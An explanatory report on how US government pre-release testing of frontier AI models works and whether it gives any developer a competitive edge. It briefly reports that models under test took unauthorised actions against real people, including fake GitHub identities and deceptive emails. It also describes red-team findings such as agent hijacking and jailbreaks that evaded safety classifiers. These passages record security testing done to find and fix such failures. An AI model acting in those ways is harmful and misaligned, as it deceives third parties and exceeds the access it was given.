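# Competition between US AI developers and whether government pre-release access gives any firm an advantage

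## What is government pre-release access, and which US developers give it?

Government pre-release access means that an AI developer lets government staff test a model before the public can use it. In the United States, the testing runs mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By May 2026, five American developers had agreed to take part: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The testers focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. They mainly check whether a model could help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon.

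The same five firms compete for the same customers. An office that sees each firm's next product early, points out its flaws and perhaps affects its release date could give some of them an advantage, or it could have little effect on the competition.

### The five developers

OpenAI sells subscriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT and charges other businesses to use the GPT models behind it. Anthropic does the same with its Claude models but focuses more on business customers and programmers. Google builds its Gemini models into search, phones and office software, and sells access to them through its cloud service. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is the party to the CAISI agreement. Microsoft sells cloud computing and the Copilot assistants, and offers customers its own models as well as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. xAI, Elon Musk's company, sells the chatbot Grok. It has since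 become SpaceXAI, and Musk has promised another name change, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

These rivals are also one another's suppliers and investors. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing power. Google has invested in Anthropic and has a deal to supply it with computing power, as do Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). So when an OpenAI model is late, Microsoft has one fewer product to sell. A late Claude model helps Google as a competitor but may hurt it as a supplier and shareholder.

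### What the testers do with an unreleased model

Much of the work is measuring what evaluators call "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent way to measure it in chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, worked with CAISI on a set of 600 questions about topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the process that makes a useful substance may also make a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

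Scale and CAISI do not share the test questions with developers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability the tests are meant to measure. Developers therefore cannot run this test themselves, which is one reason a government test might be useful even to a firm with a large safety staff.

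Other tests, such as red-teaming, have no set of correct answers. In red-teaming, testers attack a product as a hostile user would and record what fails. CyberScoop, drawing on OpenAI's account, reported that government testers had studied ChatGPT's capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and other areas of national security. It reported that the work later extended to OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

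AI models are sold with safeguards. Developers train them to decline dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, block some of the requests and answers that get past the training. According to NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. They do so because when a protected model declines to write code that exploits a software flaw, for example, testers cannot know whether it lacks the skill or the safeguards blocked the request. The difference matters because users find wordings that get past safeguards, and someone who stole a copy of the model could remove them. Testing the unprotected version shows what the model could do in the worst case, and comparing it with the version meant for sale shows how much of that the safeguards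 prevent.

Testing this way also carries risks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which often works with CAISI, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key cyber classifiers. Nolan reported that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails.

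The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, meaning facilities and networks open only to people with security clearance. NIST gives no reason, but a plausible one is that good test questions about nerve agents or weak points in military networks would themselves reveal dangerous information. Officials who know enough to write such questions can't share that knowledge in a company's office. But a developer with few cleared staff may learn only part of what a classified test finds.

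### How the five joined

CAISI was originally the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced its first agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and each firm would also collaborate on research into measuring and reducing models' risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the firms. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that such memoranda are not legally binding.

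The Trump administration kept the office but changed its name and its brief. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 3, 2025), Lutnick announced the new name, CAISI, and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security." The office's new tasks were to reach voluntary agreements with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and compare American systems with foreign ones. It was also told to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That task fits a little awkwardly with testing, because the office must defend abroad the same industry whose models it examines.

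Day-to-day work with the two original partners seems to have continued without a break. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the company as one of the first to enter such voluntary agreements. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI had worked with both firms to identify security problems in their systems and that both had made improvements as a result.

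Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. NIST's announcement that day said that CAISI's earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to align with the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy programme. That sentence did not name the earlier partners, and NIST did not describe the changes. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic. Classified testing appears to be new, since the 2024 announcement did not mention it and the 2025 brief had CAISI leading *unclassified* evaluations. Other agencies may lead the classified ones. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

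NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That total appears to include evaluations done after release as well as before, and it isn't broken down by company, so outsiders can't tell how many times the government has tested each developer's models.

CAISI, the office that ran these tests, changed directors in the spring. Chris Fall took over after Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job four days into it. White House officials had worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, which reported the episode, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it one had not passed. Any advantage a firm gains from its agreement therefore depends on an office that a commerce secretary can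 redirect with a press release, as has in effect happened once. In the autumn of 2026 the office's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. The mandate on NIST's CAISSI page is nearly identical to the 2025 text apart from the new abbreviation, and agreements with developers remain voluntary. Some NIST notices still use the name CAISI.

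### What the public knows about the terms

The announcements only summarise the agreements, and they give little or no information on four points that matter to a competitor.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone with a copy of them has the product. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement states whether developers give the government the weights or keep them and let testers use the model remotely. The 2026 wording, that developers "provide CAISI with models", could mean either.

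There is also no public promise to publish results. The 2026 announcement refers to information-sharing and to "voluntary product improvements", which implies that findings are shared with the developer and within the government. The published material is mostly about other companies. The notices that NIST lists for the office include assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, papers on method, and some joint exercises with the British institute, at least one of which was a pre-release test from the office's first years. Customers therefore have little public information for comparing Claude and Gemini by their government tests.

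Neither announcement specifies how long before launch a developer should deliver a model, and CAISI has no published deadline for finishing with it. A separate arrangement for the models most capable of hacking, under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, allows reviews of up to 30 days.

Nothing in the published terms gives CAISI the power to stop a release. The June order likewise disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Other parts of the government have stronger tools. Forlini reports that the administration used export controls the same month to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, which did not require a clause in a testing agreement.

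### Who had not signed

On June 24, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to give the government pre-release access. According to the report, the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Muse models, answered, *"We hope to sign the agreement soon"* (Hale, 2026). Tom's Hardware had written in May that every major American frontier laboratory now took part, which is true only if Meta is not counted as one.

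As of early December 2026, no one appears to have announced that Meta signed an agreement. NIST's list of notices includes no agreement with Meta, but it also omits the May 2026 agreements, so Meta's absence is weak evidence that it hasn't signed one. Meta has engaged with the government in other ways. It attended a White House meeting on August 4 at which, Nolan reported, the companies present accepted an unpublished framework for reviews under the June order. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

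That accord is separate from the CAISI agreements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that its next milestone is the hiring of outside safety auditors by December 31. The accord covers how the companies govern themselves, so signing it is not evidence that a company sends CAISI its unreleased models. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not one of the accord's six signatories.

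| Developer | Announced agreement with CAISI | Named in reports of the August 4 meeting | Signed the September 29 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI | May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | None found | Yes | Yes |

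Reporters named only some of the companies at the August meeting, so xAI may have been there too. Both CAISI announcements omit Amazon, which develops the Nova models, and Nvidia, which sells chips but also publishes its own models. Whether either company is a holdout depends on whether its models count as frontier models, and *The New York Times* evidently did not count them.

### Three possible advantages

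"Advantage" can mean three separate things here, and a firm may have one of them without the others.

A developer may gain from being tested. Government specialists may find a flaw that its own staff missed, and the developer can tell cautious buyers that the government tested its model. If all five developers get tests of the same quality, they gain an advantage over developers that get no test, but not over each other.

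Differences in review speed could also give one firm an advantage. Suppose two developers finish comparable models on the same day, and officials take 10 days to test one and 25 to test the other. If both firms wait for the result, the firm with the quicker review reaches the market 15 days earlier, even if neither test finds anything. If both reviews took 25 days, both firms would lose sales, but neither would gain a lead. The published CAISI terms set no timetable, so they contain no assurance that two firms will wait equally long.

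Finally, a firm may gain from being inside the system, regardless of what the tests find or how long they take. Insiders know rules that others cannot read, because the framework that the White House finalised in August was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They can also argue about those rules with the officials who write them. Nolan found smaller developers worried that customers would move to "government-approved" models, and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, unsure whether they could submit theirs. Others whom she cites think that a company outside the framework may catch up faster because it faces fewer hurdles. A firm can also be only partly inside. Meta was present in August and signed in September, so it may know the government's review rules as well as Microsoft does,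 even though it has no announced agreement to show CAISI a model before release.

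## Who can delay a release, for how long, and under what rules?

No published rule requires a developer to wait for government test results before releasing a model. The reviews are voluntary, so officials can ask for a delay, but the developer normally has to agree to it. The June order gives officials a procedure for reviewing a model early, with a 30-day limit on one stage and no limit on the rest. Officials can also use export controls, a stronger tool that the order did not create or restrict.

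### The June order, step by step

The order grew out of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model able to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed general release and gave a preview to 150 important players in cyber defence, hoping they would fix the flaws before criminals and foreign adversaries learned of them. The June order adds an earlier stage, so that government staff see a model first, followed by chosen partners and then ordinary customers.

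The procedure is in section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three bodies 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and electronic surveillance agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

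The agencies' first task was to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A developer can run a public benchmark on its own computers to see how its model scores, but for this one it depends on officials, who share their assessments "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

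The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. A developer can ask for that decision while a model is still under development. The director does not need the developer's consent, and the developer has no right of appeal. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Koopman reads the text correctly, but the label probably matters less before a release than after it. NSA staff can't run a benchmark on a model they don't have, so a developer that doesn't share an unreleased model mainly risks the label after launch, when anyone can buy access.

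Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the provision the same way. Press accounts often get the end of this period wrong. The Record described it as running to public release, and Breaking Defense as 30 days before publication. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, and therefore no limit on the total wait before public release.

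Suppose a developer gives officials a model on March 1 and they use the full 30 days. Partners then receive it on March 31 and have exclusive access for 45 days. The public gets the model on May 15, after 75 days, of which the order limited only the first 30. If the developer had otherwise planned a general release on March 20, the delay is 56 days. It would be shorter for a developer that had wanted a partner stage anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The order also has no rule for what happens on day 31 if the testers haven't finished, or for what a developer should do if the testers find something alarming.

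The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order states that the purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it sets no selection criteria, no maximum number of partners and no rule for resolving disagreements. A separate provision directs CISA to make covered models available, where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A developer choosing on commercial grounds would be unlikely to pick these recipients first.

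A firm with close rivals also risks leaks when it hands over an unreleased product. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the agencies to write them. The Congressional Research Service warned that participating firms may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and that a federal store of such details could attract attackers. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need some other basis for a claim, such as a contract with the agency.

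Section 3 ends with the clause disclaiming any mandatory licence. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a compulsory system, but the clause does not rule out blocking a model by other means. Section 5 expressly preserves any authority that agencies already have by law.

### How 90 days became 30

The first version of the executive order would have given the government much longer. On May 20, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported on a draft under which developers would share their models at least 90 days before public release and give access to certain operators of critical infrastructure. The White House had planned a signing event for May 21, and many of the companies involved had intended to send executives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump called it off, telling reporters that the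 United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Breaking Defense reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had led the opposition to the draft. The Record wrote that industry leaders had reportedly been pressing for a 14-day review.

| Version | Length of government access | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|
| May draft, as Axios reported it | At least 90 days | Public release |
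| Industry's reported request | 14 days | Not reported |
| June order | Up to 30 days | Release to trusted partners |

The May draft's 90 days were a minimum that ended at public release, and infrastructure operators could have received access during that period. The 30 days that replaced them are a maximum that ends when partners receive access. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply "without delaying new model releases", but a model that spends 30 days with the government and 70 with partners would reach the public later than one that met the May draft's minimum exactly.

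Sacks's claim can still hold, because a developer with a finished model usually has other work to do before launch, such as running its own safety tests or preparing enough computing power to serve customers. If the government's 30 days overlap with that work and the partner stage is short, the process may not delay the release.

### What is known of the August framework

The agencies had to turn section 3 into working rules, and some developers helped draft them. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models. *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials shared a draft with selected firms, which sent back edits. White House staff then presented the final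 version at the August 4 meeting.

No one was allowed to scan or photograph the draft framework, and Axios found that even the firms in the room were essentially working from memory. That reduces insiders' advantage, though a firm that edited the draft still knows far more than one that never saw it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies remained uninformed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

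Outsiders know the framework's contents only from reporters' unnamed sources, so all of the details are provisional. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Its sources described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". In September a source told Axios that the definition still amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise, but developers who haven't seen it can't use it to plan a launch.

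The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models and includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict them after release. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that rivals OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly proposed "an equal playing field" on which the government would cover every highly capable model, open or closed. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, also had staff in the August meetings, and Huang had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing doesn't prove that Huang changed the outcome. But the exemption suggests that helping to draft the rules gave OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-established CAISI partners, less control over them than critics of insider influence might expect.

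Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. That makes sense for testing, because results from an early version may not apply to the product customers get. But a developer has little work left on a nearly finished model, so the government's 30 days are less likely to overlap with that work and more likely to delay the release.

The other term covers use of the models during the review. Submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opens them, and, in Axios's words, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, which seems the likelier reading, though it could also mean government staff. If Nolan is right, a review could stop a developer from using its best model for its own research and programming for up to a month, while a rival outside the framework kept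 using its own.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish about it. The framework appears not to have been published by early December.

### Who does the testing

The June order moved the centre of federal testing away from CAISI, at least for hacking. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others, when they design the benchmark and the framework. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes Commerce's role as assisting. The order does not list Commerce among those the NSA director consults before declaring a model covered. CAISI, which has two years of experience testing unreleased models, therefore has no guaranteed say in the decision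 that starts the 30-day procedure.

The government took months to settle which agencies would do what. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on August 12 that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Reviews would reportedly involve officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge. In September, Axios' sources still could not say how a developer should approach the government or who would examine its model. A firm whose staff already know the right officials may lose less time to this confusion than a newcomer.

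CAISI publishes little about American models, and an assessment that begins with a classified benchmark is even harder to publish. A developer would therefore have trouble proving a good result to customers, and would be less likely to lose them over a bad one.

The administration also briefly tried to decide when a foreign government could test American models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

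If the American review took 30 days and the British one 20, a developer that wanted both results before launch would wait 50 days for tests run in sequence, compared with 30 for tests run at the same time. The developer could also skip the British test, which no US rule requires, but it would lose whatever the institute would have found. Reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, so the request may have burdened only two of the five developers. On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

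### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, leaves the decision to delay with the companies. It calls for four layers of control at each developer. Staff monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. Mascellino notes that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

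The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about 10 people to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text allows for later legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Until then, a board committee could hold back only its own company's model. A company can also do this without an accord, as OpenAI did the day before the signing when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

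*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg conceived the accord and circulated the draft, and that Huang gathered support for it. Meta, the one large developer that had reportedly not agreed to CAISI testing in June, therefore had the largest role in writing a text that its competitors signed three months later. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed, and there appears to have been no report by early December that Microsoft had signed since. Microsoft has probably lost little in the race to release models, because the accord neither speeds up a government review nor grants access to one.

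### What power lets officials hold back a model?

The order itself provides no authority to delay a release. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, the administration could lawfully create a compulsory permit system only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by persuading Congress to pass a new one. According to the same analysis, courts would quickly stop an attempt to run such a system without statutory backing.

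Export controls have a different legal basis. They restrict what may leave the country or reach foreign nationals, and the Commerce Department already administers them. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic removed both from public access. The order's no-licence clause did not prevent this because it covers only section 3. The order does not settle whether Congress meant export law to cover a chatbot that Americans use at home.

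Most of the pressure since then has come as requests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that later in June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, although the August framework did not yet exist and the order gives neither office the power to restrict a release. The order makes the heads of both offices advisers on the NSA director's decision.

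Critics on both left and right conclude that the voluntary system is compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described it as a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress, made a similar case based mainly on the order of events. The government restricted Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limit that Altman publicly called "bad news". In July, the administration reportedly gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which suggests that OpenAI needed permission.

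A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to a repost in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may be accurate in the strict legal sense, since nobody has produced a licence or a rule requiring one. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to give up its planned open launch, such as its government contracts and its own worries about misuse. A source told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Still, Altman's complaint shows that OpenAI gave up the open launch because officials asked, and the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

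The legal objection in Just Security and the practical one from the two think tanks are compatible. A court can strike down a permit requirement or review an export restriction, but it has little to review when a developer accepts a request. To test the government's power, a developer would have to refuse, then wait to see whether officials used export controls or some other tool against it. Its model might be off the market during the case while its rivals' models stayed on sale.

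## What does a developer get back from letting the government test its model?

The clearest benefit is free security testing by specialists, who have found faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. A developer may also learn early what officials measure, influence future standards, and gain a test record to show cautious buyers. There is less evidence for those benefits, and to get any of them a developer has to reveal a good deal about its product.

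### Faults found and fixed

The best-documented cases date from September 2025. In CAISI's very short account, NIST said the office's joint evaluations with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had led to "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The details therefore come from the tested companies, which had reason to present the work as a success.

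CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI gave the testers early access to learn how the system worked. After the product's release, they attacked it and found two previously unknown security flaws. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but the testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hostile text that an agent reads during a task changes what it does. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

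The best-known faults that CAISI found were in a product customers were already using. Early access helped the testers know where to look, but a security researcher with no government agreement could also have attacked the released version.

The British work is a better example of repairs before launch. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in July and August. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. These findings added to OpenAI's own testing of its biological safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours. The findings somewhat overstate the danger, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and let them read its monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI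 acknowledged that real attackers would have found some of the faults much harder to reach.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers. The two institutes tested several versions, some of them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before launch, and found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic patched some of the faults. One attack exposed a weakness so general that the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic didn't say how long the repairs took, and it credited "government red-teamers" collectively, so readers can't tell which findings were CAISI's.

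Neither post proves that the company would have missed these faults without government help. OpenAI's comes closest, because the attack required combining conventional hacking with knowledge of how AI agents fail, and CAISI's team had expertise in both.

### What private testers can't supply

Developers can get much of this testing from private testers. The safety reports they publish with new models, called system cards, cover both government and private testing. The results below come from two OpenAI system cards, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

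| Model | Tester | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | No broad increase in dangerous biological ability over a GPT-5 version with guardrails removed; in expert probing, a marginal increase in hacking ability over GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts; testers developed a jailbreak of its hacking safeguards in six hours |
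| GPT-5.5 | Irregular, a private security laboratory | Model solved 7 of 11 long hacking scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a nonprofit | Model beat all expert scores on tests of biological knowledge |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Model obeyed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
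| GPT-6 Astra | Four private red-teaming organisations | Testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

Irregular's published results on hacking are more detailed than CAISI's, although CAISI may have told OpenAI more in private. CAISI's biology test is harder to replace. CAISI worked with other parts of the government to check whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help to *experts* in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security.

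Government testing of models for nuclear risks is even harder to replace, since much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes joint work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Anthropic supplied the technical skill, and the government supplied subject knowledge that Anthropic could not have bought on the open market at any price.

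OpenAI mostly got reassurance from CAISI's published GPT-5.5 results, which supported its judgement that the model was more capable than its predecessors but not drastically more dangerous. That has some commercial value, because a developer that trusts the results can avoid adding restrictions that annoy customers. But a rival with similar results from private testers could reach the same decision.

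The government's review of GPT-6 Astra also seems to have produced few changes. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had completed the standard testing process with the government and that officials had requested no changes. The commentary expresses doubt that the testers understand what is going on. Officials may also have found problems that they did not think worth a request. OpenAI had itself put Astra in its highest category of hacking danger and strengthened the safeguards accordingly, so it did not need the government to tell it that the model was risky.

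Government testers also can't always complete their checks. OpenAI updated its safeguards after British testers jailbroke GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from verifying the final safeguards. The institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well others could monitor the model when it worked as an agent.

A developer can also release a model without a government test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The White House had asked that month for British tests to be delayed, which may have influenced the decision. Still, Anthropic had praised the institute's work a year earlier and was now willing to launch without its test.

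### Knowing the tests and shaping the standards

A developer that knows what officials measure can look for problems in those areas before it submits a model. The GPT-5.5 card describes CAISI's general approach, which included hacking puzzles, a benchmark for finding software flaws, and hands-on probing by specialists. Rivals can read the card too, so a tested firm would have an edge only if it knew something the card leaves out.

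The test questions would be the most useful extra knowledge a developer could gain, but officials try to keep them secret, as CAISI does with its chemistry test and the NSA does with its classified benchmark. In July 2026, NIST also launched a testing platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A tested firm may still learn which kinds of results worry officials and whom to call about them. That is useful, but it won't let the firm train a model to pass.

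Influence over standards could be worth more. If a future standard required developers to document safeguard tests the way Anthropic already does, Anthropic could comply with almost no extra work, while Google might have to rebuild its process. CAISI is well placed to shape such standards, because NIST has it help companies develop voluntary standards and describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

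OpenAI and Anthropic started this work early, and their first agreements provided for joint research on measuring capabilities and risks, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Microsoft now has a similar role, and its *Advancing AI evaluation* describes plans to contribute technical expertise and operating experience to improve test methods.

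Firms without an agreement have other ways to take part. The institute's original research consortium included Google, Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST is also accepting public comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift until February 22, 2027. A company whose engineers regularly talk to the testers probably has more influence than one that submits a comment. But access doesn't guarantee success, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when the August framework reportedly exempted open-weight models.

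### Reassuring buyers

A bank or hospital can't easily check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it may treat government testing as evidence that the developer is careful. Developers seem to expect this. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists CAISI and UK AISI among its outside testers, along with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Microsoft wrote that its work with the US and UK governments would help build "public trust and confidence" in advanced AI.

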